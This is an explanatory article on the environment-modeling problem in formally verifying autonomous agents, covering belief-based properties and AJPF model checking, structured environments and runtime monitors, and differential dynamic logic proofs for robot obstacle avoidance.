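# The environment-modeling problem in verifying autonomous agents

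## What a proof about an agent assumes about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. Engineers use it routinely in designing computer chips, and researchers have extended it to autonomous agents, meaning robots, vehicles, spacecraft and programs that choose their own actions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes three ingredients: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and the property that should hold (Φ). A verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the answer is no, it usually provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ.

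The environment-modeling problem arises because a proof about an agent relies on a model of the agent's environment. Engineers can define exactly what passes between a chip or a device driver and its surroundings, but nobody can do the same for a car on a city street. A proof about a driverless car therefore holds for a description of the street, which may differ from the real one.

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, describes the agent and its surroundings as two halves of a loop. The surroundings have a state, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars nearby. Sensors turn some of that state into readings, which are all the agent receives. The agent updates its own internal state and sends commands to its actuators (brakes, motors, steering), which act on the surroundings, and the sensors then take new readings. A proof establishes that the two halves, running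 together, satisfy the property Φ. An engineer who swaps in a different environment therefore needs a new proof, even if the agent's code stays the same.

An environment model is the description of everything outside the agent, against which the engineer verifies it. An environment assumption is a stated condition on the surroundings that the proof needs in order to hold. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the role of assumptions as a single implication:

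(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The model is m, and x is the material that went into it, such as training data. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Ĝ is the guarantee proved about the model. On the right, w is the real system, e is its real environment, and G is the guarantee people want. A is an assumption about m, x, w and e together (u). If A fails, Ĝ still holds for the model, but the proof doesn't establish G for the real system.

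Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, which link the agent's readings to its surroundings. They infer that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

### Always, eventually, believes

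Specifications for agents usually use temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p holds at every future moment ("always"), and ♢p means that p holds at some future moment ("eventually"). A safety property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property has the form ♢good, meaning that something good eventually happens. Attie (2008), in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, separates the two by how they fail. Once a database has returned a wrong answer, nothing it does later can undo the failure, so a safety failure happens at a definite time. A query that has waited an hour may still get its answer, so the wait alone doesn't violate liveness.

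Verification of agents often needs a third symbol, B, for "believes". It suits the BDI agent, a program built from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (chosen plans). A belief here is an entry in the program's store of facts, and it may be wrong. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use B to replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. The new property is much easier to prove because it concerns only the program's memory and needs no model of the physical world. It is also much weaker, since a car that hits a pedestrian its camera missed can still satisfy it while violating the original property. Dennis and colleagues accept this and state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not the external effects of those decisions. The method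 remains in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the sample property that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

### A robot with two beliefs

The smallest worked example is in Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A robot's sensor software passes the decision-making agent two environmental predicates (true-or-false facts), "obstacle" and "path". The agent has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if it believes there is one. The property to verify is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop.

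Model checking determines whether a property holds by automatically exploring every run of a finite model. Two predicates give four possible inputs, and the outcome depends on which plan takes priority.

| Input | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | neither plan applies | neither plan applies |
| Obstacle only | stops | stops |
| Path only | follows the path | follows the path |
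| Obstacle and path | stops | follows the path: property violated |

The fault shows only in the last row. A tester who tried each plan separately would find nothing wrong. Dennis reports that errors like this, where several events coincide, are typical of those the method catches.

The environment model here contains no physics, so any combination of predicates may arrive at any step, whatever the robot has just done. Dennis calls this an unstructured environment. It assumes very little, but the search grows quickly because n predicates give 2ⁿ combinations at every step. Designers therefore remove combinations or sequences that they believe impossible, which yields a structured environment. For a cruise control, for example, Dennis assumes that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time.

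Suppose the robot's designer does the same, reasoning that a path with an obstacle on it is not a path, and deletes the last row. Both versions of the robot are correct on the other three rows, so the verifier now passes the faulty one. If separate pieces of software detect paths and obstacles, they can still report both at once, and the faulty version will drive on.

### Models that allow too much, and models that allow too little

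An abstraction is a simpler model that stands in for a more detailed system. It is an over-approximation if it allows every real behavior and perhaps some impossible ones, and an under-approximation if it allows only some of the real behaviors. A safety proof shows that the model has no bad runs. If the model is an over-approximation, the proof also holds for the real system, because every real run is also a run of the model. If it is an under-approximation, the real system may still have a bad run that the model leaves out.

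A counterexample found in an under-approximation of the environment is real, while one found in an over-approximation may be spurious. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik state the general rule in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*: for properties of all runs, over-approximation preserves truth and under-approximation preserves falsity. An environment model can also allow impossible events while omitting real ones, and then neither a proof nor a counterexample transfers automatically.

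The standard way to argue that R lies inside M is to show that the abstract model can match every step of a more concrete one, as Pulte explains to students in *Hoare logic and Model checking*. But the concrete model is also mathematical. Pulte adds the condition that it must be a good model of the real artifact, and no step-by-step proof can establish that a model of a street is a good one.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent case of under-approximation from software, where the object under proof is a code library and its environment is whatever program calls it. OSS-Verify, a project of the AI developer Anthropic and its partner Theorem, assigned an AI agent to prove that existing test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash. Each test program typically makes one fixed sequence of calls.

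Lim and colleagues use a small library as an illustration. Its test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof is correct for every input up to 64 megabytes. But the library compares the length of each request with the total size of the stream instead of the number of bytes remaining. On a stream of 64 bytes, a caller that reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more will read 16 bytes past the end. The proof does not cover this case because the test program reads only once, although callers are allowed to read twice.

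If a model lets calls to a library arrive in any order, it produces crashes that no well-behaved caller could cause, such as a read from a stream that nobody has opened, and these false alarms defeat the proof. Lim and colleagues instead use rules extracted from the library's code and documentation to generate every legal order of calls and no illegal ones. Traffic has no such documentation. Seshia and colleagues expect that an over-approximate model of rush-hour traffic would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice. Avoiding such reports is the main reason designers restrict their models, but each restriction risks excluding behavior that really occurs.

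### Why "eventually" is harder

"Eventually" properties carry over only under stricter conditions. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses a setting in which every state has a successor and every run is infinite. The argument above still works there, because if every run in M reaches something good and R lies inside M, every real run reaches it too.

A real system can match its specification's visible behavior and still stall. Suppose a specification lets a database accept queries and answer them. An implementation that accepts a query and then does nothing has taken no step that the specification forbids, so matching its visible behavior against the specification will not reveal that the answer never comes. Attie shows that this kind of matching preserves safety but not liveness. A liveness requirement makes only some of the specification's runs acceptable,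 here those in which every query gets a response, and a real run may match one of the others. The proof must also show that acceptable runs of the implementation match acceptable runs of the specification.

A generous environment model causes a different difficulty, because it can permit runs in which an expected event never happens. In the unstructured environment, Dennis's robot may never follow a path, even with its priorities set correctly, because one permitted run has an obstacle at every step. Similarly, an agent may never believe it has reached its goal, because an arbitrary stream of predicates need not include the one for arrival. To prove that either event eventually happens, the designer has to assume something like "obstacles clear sooner or later". That assumption removes runs from the model, just as deleting a row of the table did. It is also hard to check, because no finite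 period of observation can refute it. Lim and colleagues make the same point about the rule that a program must eventually close every stream it opens.

### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

If the assumptions contradict one another, the model has no runs, and any claim about all its runs is vacuously true. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, documentation for a verification tool, gives an example that assumes x is both greater than 2 and less than 1, then asserts that a function f returns 2 for x. The rule passes whatever f does. The same would happen with the robot if the assumptions were that there is never an obstacle, never a path, and always at least one of the two. The robot with the wrong priorities would pass, and so would any other program. Alloy's *Overconstraint*, a page for users of another modeling tool, warns that a model with no examples cannot have counterexamples either.

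A proof can be vacuous even when its assumptions don't contradict each other. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example of the property that every request is eventually acknowledged, which any system satisfies if its environment never makes a request. They quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found in the 1990s that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. Tools such as Certora's now check for contradictory preconditions automatically.

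In *Finding Environment Guarantees*, Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel (2007) propose a subtler check, which tests whether a property would still hold if an arbitrary component replaced the one under test. If it would, the environment model alone guarantees the property, and the proof gives no evidence about the component. They applied the check to a published verification of TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions, and found that the environment model alone guaranteed several essential properties because the earlier modelers had oversimplified the environment. The check does not find every error in an environment model, so passing it is weak evidence that the model is right.

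### What a modeler may not know

Seshia distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about an environment, and a drive home can illustrate them all.

Uncertainty about parameters is the mildest kind. The driver knows how braking works but not how slippery the road is. Seshia puts the braking distance from 20 meters per second at 24 to 48 meters, depending on the surface. An engineer can measure the surface or verify the car against the whole range, an over-approximation that has little downside here.

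When the dynamics are uncertain, the modeler knows what to track but not how it will change. For example, a driver can judge the position and speed of a car in the next lane but cannot tell whether it is about to pull out. If a model allowed every car to swerve at any moment, a collision would nearly always be possible in dense traffic, and verification would again produce false alarms.

Under uncertainty about variables, the modeler does not know what to track. A driver who has thought about cars, cyclists and pedestrians has not considered a mattress sliding off a trailer. Over-approximation helps little, because letting every listed variable take any value still leaves out the unlisted ones. Dennis's robot has the same weakness in front of a glass door that its sensors cannot detect. The agent receives "path, no obstacle", one of the four inputs in the table, follows the path as its verified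 plans require, and hits the door. Seshia considers uncertainty about dynamics and about variables much harder to handle than uncertainty about parameters.

### Where the views part

Approaches differ first in how much of the world they model. A model limited to the predicates that reach the agent requires few assumptions, but little can be concluded from it about collisions. Adding vehicles, roads and other drivers makes it possible to prove something about collisions, but only under further assumptions that may be false. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge recommend "judicious under-approximation" and call domain knowledge crucial, which is sensible advice but leaves how much to model to the modeler's judgment.

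They also differ in whether anyone can check the model against reality. A program can detect an obstacle and a path arriving together and report that an assumption has failed, but the glass door produces no such signal. Some researchers conclude that engineers should write assumptions as explicit contracts or monitor them during operation. Others conclude that engineers should quantify their uncertainty, and still others that no model of an open world can be trusted enough to support a proof.

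Once an assumption fails, the proof no longer covers the agent's behavior, which raises the question of what the agent should do next. Dennis lists logging the violation for later analysis, handing control to a human operator and entering a fail-safe mode, without choosing among them. Seshia adds that the broken assumption must be detected well before the property fails, while the agent can still act on the warning.

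## First view: verify the agent's choices under every possible input

Many autonomous systems have two layers of software. A control system does the continuous work, such as steering along a route or firing thrusters to hold an orbit. A separate program makes the larger decisions, often in place of a human pilot or operator. Dennis and colleagues propose to verify only the decision program. They argue that the most important thing to show is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They make no claim about what the choice does in the world, and they doubt that anyone could, because nobody can exhaustively check a system together with its continuous, unpredictable surroundings.

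Dennis and colleagues also object to detailed world models on practical grounds. Such a model contains many assumptions in its executable code, where the people who rely on the proof, and sometimes even the modelers, cannot see them. Dennis and colleagues would rather start with very few assumptions and state each additional one as a written premise.

### What the property becomes

Dennis and colleagues propose replacing □¬bad with □B¬bad, which they describe as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Read strictly, this description means □¬B bad, a slightly different formula. An agent with no belief either way satisfies □¬B bad but violates □B¬bad. Of the two, their tool can check only □¬B bad, because its property language allows B only in front of a simple positive fact.

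Many of the properties they actually prove tie an action to a belief in its favor. For an adaptive cruise control they proved

□(A accelerate → B safe)

where A means that the agent performs the action. Whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. This is more demanding than it looks. If the distance sensor never reports anything, the agent never believes it is in danger, so it satisfies □¬B bad at any speed. To satisfy the formula above, it has to stop accelerating.

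### Checking the real program against every input

The tool is MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), a framework that consists mainly of a toolkit and a model checker. The toolkit is for writing interpreters in Java for BDI languages such as Gwendolen, which all the examples below use. The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), explores every run of an agent program. AJPF works on the code that will control the robot, not on a model of that code, so only the inputs need modeling. Checking the code itself is slow, and Dennis and colleagues call this slowness their most urgent problem.

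To model the inputs, an engineer lists every environmental predicate that the sensor software can pass to the agent. Each time the agent acts, a small Java program that stands in for the world supplies a randomly chosen subset of the list. In a simulation, each run would sample only one case. AJPF runs on a special Java virtual machine that saves its state at every random choice and later returns to try the others, so the search covers every possible choice.

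The difference matters for rare coincidences. Suppose a fault appears only if one particular input out of 16 arrives at three successive steps. If all inputs are equally likely, a random simulation has one chance in 4,096 of producing that sequence on each attempt, while the model checker always reaches it. Engineers therefore write an unstructured environment as a random choice of inputs, but AJPF checks every possible choice. AJPF checks a structured environment just as exhaustively, but over fewer inputs.

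Even an unstructured environment requires some assumptions. Dennis and colleagues compile the list of predicates by hand, and they would like to automate this so that nobody overlooks an input. They treat reasoning as instantaneous, so inputs change only when the agent acts. When they model several agents exchanging messages, they leave out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents.

The method finds faults that testing misses. Dennis and colleagues applied it to a program for satellites flying in formation, which its developers had already tested on a physical rig and in simulations where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures. Model checking exposed gaps in the program when information changed quickly, such as when a thruster that the agent had just fixed reported a new fault, or when a thruster broke after the agent had already aborted the maneuver. The programmers added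 plans for these cases.

In the satellite example, the number of states and the checking time also grow quickly as the possible inputs increase. With no thruster failures and one target position, AJPF explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could break, checking a similar property took 16,609 states and almost 79 minutes. For a stronger property, that the satellite reaches its position despite a repairable fault, checking was feasible only when just one thruster could break.

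### Five steps, and a search for a survivor

Dennis and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. Write the agent program and describe everything that can pass into and out of it.
2. Model check the agent in a coarse over-approximation of its environment, built from the list of inputs.
3. If there are reasonable hypotheses about the environment, state them in logic and deduce further properties from them.
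4. If the agent changes, return to step 1. If knowledge of the environment changes, revise only step 3.
5. For several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

The slow search in step 2 does not depend on the hypotheses in step 3, so an engineer who learns something new about the world only has to redo the deduction in step 4.

The worked example is a robot that searches a collapsed building for a buried survivor. The building is represented as a three-by-three grid. Whenever the robot requests sensor input, the environment either reports a human or does not. Under these conditions, AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has been in every square.

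That result concerns only the robot's memory. The program records its new square as a belief just before it orders the motors to move, so a robot with a jammed wheel would also come to believe that it had visited all nine squares. To conclude that the robot really finds the survivor, Dennis and colleagues add three premises:

- **Accurate sensors:** the robot believes it sees a human if, and only if, the two are in the same square.
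- **Working motors:** the robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it is in that square.
- **A stationary human:** the survivor is in some square and stays there.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees a human. By the AJPF result, it eventually believes it is in the survivor's square. Because its motors work, it is in that square, and because the survivor has not moved, the survivor is there too. Accurate sensors then make the robot believe it sees a human, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point the robot does believe it sees a human, and because its sensors are accurate, the human is there.

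Each premise is necessary. If the survivor moves, they may always be in a square the robot has just left. The sensor premise rules out both a missed human, which would defeat the search, and a false sighting, which would end it in the wrong place. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method requires writing "the human does not move" into the theorem, because a simulated world could contain the same assumption without anyone noticing.

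They then add a second robot that lifts rubble. They use AJPF to prove separately that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone and that the lifter frees the person when it receives the message. If messages arrive, these results imply that once the searcher believes it has found a survivor, the lifter will eventually believe the survivor is free. In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. Without assuming that the "clear" report eventually comes, the researchers could prove only that the lifter will form the intention to free the survivor.

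### Sixteen inputs for a cruise control

The best-documented test of structured environments uses a simple cruise control agent. The agent receives four predicates: "safe" (to accelerate), "at speed limit", "driver brakes" and "driver accelerates". Each is true or false, so an unstructured environment allows 2⁴ = 16 inputs at every step.

Suppose the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe. That removes the four inputs with "driver accelerates" and without "safe", leaving 12. Suppose also that the driver never presses both pedals at once. Four of the original inputs have both pedals down, but two of these are already removed, so 10 remain.

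Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues measured how much work such assumptions save in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018). They repeated the experiment in a longer paper, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), and again with a different pair of assumptions in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021). Each time, they checked essentially the same property, that once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. Times are in minutes and seconds.

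| Version | Assumptions about the driver | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues, short paper of 2018 | accelerates only when safe; never uses both pedals | 949 states, 18:55 | 355 states, 4:45 |
| Ferrando and colleagues, longer paper of 2018 | accelerates only when safe; never uses both pedals | 4,906 states, 32:17 | 1,677 states, 8:22 |
| Ferrando and colleagues, 2021 | accelerates only when safe; accelerates before the car reaches the speed limit | 7,378 states, 12:07 | 2,947 states, 4:33 |

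Only figures in the same row are comparable. All three unstructured environments allow the same 16 inputs, but the number of states ranges from 949 to 7,378, so something else in the setup must have changed. Within each row, the assumptions reduce the number of states by at least 60%. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) published the short paper's code and results as a data collection with the same title.

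This agent satisfies the property in the unstructured environment too, so the assumptions only save time. An engineer who can wait 12 minutes has no reason to risk relying on false assumptions.

### A program that passed and then crashed

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent. The original agent ignores the accelerator pedal in unsafe conditions, and it brakes when conditions become unsafe even if the driver is accelerating. Many people think an autonomous vehicle should not override its driver, so the researchers removed both restrictions.

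The modified program fails verification in the unstructured environment, where one possible driver keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions and the car never brakes. It passes in the structured environment, which excludes that driver. When the researchers ran the program in a motorway simulation, they could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The structured environment's assumptions save time, but the proof also depends on them entirely.

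A runtime monitor, built from the same assumptions, logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. It took about 0.5 milliseconds per event on average, and this time did not grow with the length of the run. The monitor only reports the violation, so preventing the crash would take a fallback, which the experiment did not include.

Both the structured environment and the monitor come from a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. An event here is the arrival or withdrawal of a belief, or an action by the agent. For the predicate "safe", the expression is

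Safe = (bel(safe):ε ∨ not_bel(safe):ε) · Safe

The symbol ∨ means "or", the dot means "followed by", and ε marks the end of a sequence. So "safe" may arrive or disappear, and this choice repeats forever. The unstructured environment combines one such expression for each predicate, with their events interleaved in any order. Each assumption adds another expression that the events must satisfy.

Software generates a Java environment for AJPF from the combined expression. A second program uses the same expression as a monitor, reading events one at a time while the car drives. After each allowed event, the monitor replaces the expression with a new one that describes what may come next. Any event that the current expression does not allow is a violation. Because the environment and the monitor come from the same expression, an engineer cannot mistakenly verify the agent under one set of assumptions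 and monitor another. Ferrando and colleagues have not proved that the generated environment always matches the expression, though their generated unstructured environment produced exactly as many states as one they had written by hand.

Trace expressions are hard to write, so the 2021 paper adds a simpler language that compiles into them. For example, an engineer can write "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". The paper summarizes this rule as meaning that a driver accelerates only when it is safe, but the compiled rule is stricter because it also forbids "safe" from being removed while the driver is accelerating. If the car ahead brakes suddenly while the driver's foot is on the pedal, the assumption fails even though the driver has done nothing unusual, and the modified program's proof does not cover that situation.

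### Who accelerates first?

The other assumption in the 2021 paper is that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. Until the driver accelerates, the structured environment excludes every input that contains "at speed limit", which leaves six of the 12 inputs.

Ferrando and colleagues explain the rule by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the limit. But this car accelerates by itself. Its initial goal is to be at the speed limit, and it pursues that goal only while the driver is pressing neither pedal. If it starts from rest and brings itself up to the limit, it is behaving as programmed, yet the environment model excludes the run. The assumption suits a conventional cruise control, which drivers usually switch on after accelerating manually, but it is implausible for this car.

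In the longer 2018 paper, Ferrando and colleagues suggest a better version of the rule as future work, in which a car can reach the speed limit only after an acceleration "has been performed", whoever performs it. The 2021 language can express this because it allows rules of the form "the agent performs an action before believing something". Even this version can fail, because a car that enters a zone with a lower limit may be at the limit without having accelerated.

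The error weakens the result for the modified agent but does not affect the result for the original, which passes without any assumptions. It also shows how easily a false assumption about a simple system can get into a careful paper, even when written out in one line of near-English. A monitor would catch the false assumption the first time the car reached the limit unaided, although the alarm would not mean that anyone was in danger. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor does not distinguish dangerous violations from harmless ones.

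### The Mars rover

Assumptions shortened the cruise control check, but it was possible without them. Ferrando and colleagues also tried a case where the check was impossible without assumptions, a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity patrolling four waypoints. The agent receives eight predicates, which report whether the wheels, mast and arm are ready, whether a movement is complete, and whether the mast and the arm are open or closed. That gives 256 possible inputs per step, and AJPF ran out of memory and crashed in the unstructured environment.

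Some rules in the structured environment are close to certain, such as the rule that the agent never believes the mast is both open and closed. Others concern hardware, such as the rule that whenever the agent orders the mast to open, it next receives the belief that the mast is open. With these rules, AJPF finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. It proved that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with its mast open and arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling the second with its mast closed and arm open.

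The proof assumes that the mast never jams, a failure that worries engineers who send machines to Mars. To test the monitor, the researchers made the mast fail in the simulation. No "mast open" belief arrived, and the monitor reported a violation when the agent moved on to its next action, turning the wheels. The rule sets no deadline for the belief, so the monitor could not distinguish a jammed mast from a slow one until the agent did something else.

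### Work since 2025

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* recommends BDI agents for a robot's high-level decisions because AJPF can check the code that will run. The check happens before the robot operates, so it does not slow the robot down. The paper adds that engineers could translate the verified formulas into ordinary language, so people without training in logic can judge whether these are the properties they wanted. *Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, cites Gwendolen, MCAPL and an interface that connects such agents to the Robot Operating System, a common software platform for robots.

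Agents built on large language models are harder to verify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes attempts to translate an agent's plan from ordinary language into a finite model and then check the model against temporal logic. None of the studies it covers does this for realistic long tasks, whose plans may contain hundreds of actions. AJPF reads a BDI agent's beliefs and plans directly from its program, but a language model has no such list. A proof about the translated plan holds for the agent only if the translation is faithful, so verifiers have to model the agent as well as its environment.

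### Good choices on false beliefs

The main objection to this approach is that a correct choice based on a false belief can still kill someone, and it applies to the cruise-control property too. If the car's sensors miss a stationary truck and report "safe", the agent accelerates into the truck while □(A accelerate → B safe) holds throughout.

Dennis and colleagues answer that the decision program often replaces a human operator, so the relevant question is whether it decides as the human would, given the same information. A human pilot can also make good decisions and still crash because of a faulty altimeter. They leave the rest of the problem to other methods. For their cruise control, they relied on Loos and colleagues, who had used a model of physical motion to prove that cars do not collide if they keep a certain distance. Dennis and colleagues showed that their agent obeys that rule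 even though it also has goals such as reaching the speed limit, assuming that other software correctly calculates what is safe. Dennis later likewise wrote that to verify an autonomous system properly, engineers must verify every software component with a suitable tool and then combine the results.

This is a fair division of labor, and the satellite faults show that decision programs contain errors worth finding. After an accident, investigators could also use such a proof to rule out the errors it covers in the decision program and look instead at the sensors, the motors and the list of predicates. But somebody else has to justify the hardest premise, that the robot believes it sees a human if, and only if, one is there. This has to hold at every moment of the search, and no real camera is that good. Dennis and colleagues suggest replacing certainty with probability. If sensor readings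 and actions were each 98% reliable, for example, a proof might show that the agent avoids believing itself in a bad state 97% of the time, but that would still be a result about the agent's beliefs rather than its actual state.

The group's monitor can't check the sensor premise either, because it receives the same predicates as the agent. When the sensors miss the truck, the monitor records "safe" and then an acceleration, a sequence that every version of the cruise-control assumptions allows.

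## Second view: prove safety over a cautious model of physical motion

Collisions depend on where things are, not on what an agent believes about them, so the computer scientists André Platzer and Stefan Mitsch, with their collaborators, put physical motion back into the proof. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues argue that verifying only the software or only the physics misses part of how a robot behaves in its surroundings. A robot is a hybrid system, which means it mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its program decides to brake at one instant, and the robot may then need a second or more to stop. The researchers prove that the distance between the robot and every obstacle stays above zero.

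A proof that the robot moves safely needs a description of how the robot and the obstacles move, which Dennis and colleagues deliberately left out. Mitsch and colleagues make this description cautious by underestimating what the robot can do and overestimating what the obstacles can do.

### Dividing space and time

Model checking explores a finite number of states, but a robot can be in infinitely many positions. An engineer can get a finite model by dividing the floor into cells and time into steps, and recording only which cell the robot occupies at each step. This model is an over-approximation if it meets two conditions. Whenever the real robot can move from one point to another, the model must contain a move from the first point's cell to the second point's cell. The model must also treat a cell as an obstacle if an obstacle occupies any part of it. A safety proof about the cells then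 also holds for the real robot.

The condition on moves has to cover every point the robot passes through, not only the point where the step ends. Suppose a corridor is divided into cells half a meter long, with a pole in cell 6. The robot drives at 2 meters per second, and the model records its position every half second. The robot covers two cells per step, so the model can place it in cell 5 and then in cell 7. The model checker finds no collision, but the real robot hits the pole between the two samples. The engineer can fix the model by including every cell the robot touches during a step. Shorter steps would also work here, because at 0.2 seconds per step the robot moves only 40 centimeters and cannot skip a cell.

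A formula can contain the same mistake. Suppose a robot moving at 1 meter per second brakes at 1 meter per second squared for a control period of two seconds. It stops after half a meter. But the standard formula for constant acceleration, applied to the full two seconds, has the robot roll backward to where it started, because the formula continues the deceleration after the robot has stopped. The robot would then appear safe even with an obstacle 40 centimeters ahead, which it would actually hit. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this error by using a separate formula when the robot stops before the period ends.

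### False alarms and finer cells

Large cells can be sound but useless. Suppose a wall stands at the 6-meter mark, the robot needs 1 meter to stop, and its program always starts braking at the 4.5-meter mark. The real robot stops with half a meter to spare. But if one cell covers everything from 4 to 6 meters, the model records only that braking starts somewhere in that cell. The robot would hit the wall if it started braking at 5.9 meters, so the model checker reports a crash that cannot happen.

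Splitting the cell at 5 meters removes the false alarm. Braking now always starts in the cell from 4 to 5 meters, and the robot can stop in time from anywhere in it. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates such repairs. The tool checks a coarse model and replays any counterexample in a more detailed one. It reports the counterexample if it is real, and otherwise splits the cells that caused it and checks again.

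Refinement takes memory and time. Halving the width of the cells in one dimension doubles their number, so halving it in every dimension of a model that tracks six continuous quantities produces 64 times as many cells. The loop may also never end, because each split can expose another spurious counterexample.

No algorithm can remove this difficulty entirely. These systems are commonly modeled as hybrid automata. Dennis and colleagues describe a hybrid automaton as a set of states, such as "cruising" and "braking", each with its own equations for how continuous quantities change. Conditions determine when the automaton must leave a state and what values the quantities have after the switch. The reachability problem asks whether such an automaton can ever get from its starting point to a bad situation. For hybrid automata in general this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers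 it correctly in every case. Continuous quantities can store unlimited information, so a hybrid automaton can imitate any computer program. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether any given program eventually halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

Some restricted classes are decidable, such as timed automata, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate. A larger decidable class allows each quantity to change at any rate within fixed limits, provided it is reset whenever those limits change. Robots do not fit this class, because a robot's position does not reset when the robot switches from cruising to braking.

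Undecidability means that a fully automatic tool may run forever or give up, and that people may have to supply the key ideas of a proof. It does not prevent them from verifying a particular robot.

### Proof over differential equations

Platzer's approach relies on people for those ideas and avoids cells altogether. He developed differential dynamic logic, in which an engineer describes the robot and its surroundings as a short program whose steps include differential equations. A safety claim has the form

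F → [α]G

which means that if F is true at the start, then G is true after every possible run of the program α. For the ground robot, α repeats three steps any number of times:

1. Each obstacle takes any velocity in any direction, up to a maximum speed V.
2. The robot brakes, stays stopped, or, if a safety condition holds, accelerates and chooses a new curve.
3. Everything moves according to the differential equations for at most ε seconds, after which the robot can decide again.

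The equations may stop at any moment within the ε seconds, so G has to hold at every instant of the motion. The robot therefore cannot pass through a pole between two samples.

The proof leaves the bounds V and ε, the robot's braking power, and its maximum acceleration as symbols. It therefore covers both slow and fast robots, and an engineer who fits better brakes only has to substitute the new braking power. The proof also does not depend on how the robot chooses among the moves that meet the safety condition, so it applies to many different navigation programs.

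Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera, which verifies each step of an argument in this logic. It completed 85% of the steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants, facts that remain true however often the loop repeats. Later work uses a successor, KeYmaera X, whose correctness depends on a much smaller core of code.

Refinement is the counterpart here to the soundness condition for cells. One program refines another if, from any given start, it can reach only states that the other can also reach. A safety proof for the more permissive program then covers the more specific one. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use this relation to reuse proofs when engineers change a design. They express common design changes as refinements proved within the logic, so engineers need new proofs only for the part they changed.

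### How much distance does a robot need?

The safety condition in step 2 is an inequality that follows from school physics. Let v be the robot's current speed, b its minimum braking power and A its maximum acceleration. In the worst case, the robot starts accelerating just as an obstacle heads straight for it, cannot change its decision for ε seconds, and then brakes. The table gives the resulting distances for a robot with v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, and an obstacle with V = 1 m/s.

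| Part of the distance | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before it can brake | εv + Aε²/2 | 0.205 m |
| Robot's travel while braking from its new speed, v + Aε | (v + Aε)²/2b | 1.1025 m |
| Obstacle's travel until the robot has stopped | V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) | 1.15 m |
| Total | | 2.4575 m |

Adding the three formulas and rearranging gives the condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved sufficient:

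distance > v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 + 0.4575 = 2.4575 meters, as in the table. On a two-dimensional floor, the "distance" is the larger of the separations along the two axes. This measure is never more than the straight-line distance, so using it is cautious, and it simplifies the proof's arithmetic.

The inequality protects the robot only during its next decision, so the proof also needs an invariant. While the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle always exceeds v²/2b + V·v/b, the distance it needs to brake safely if it starts immediately. Suppose the robot accelerates when an obstacle is just over 2.4575 meters away. A tenth of a second later, the robot has moved 0.205 meters and the obstacle at most 0.1 meters, so more than 2.1525 meters remain. At its new speed of 2.1 m/s, the robot needs 1.1025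 + 1.05 = 2.1525 meters to brake safely. The invariant still holds, and the same reasoning applies to the next decision.

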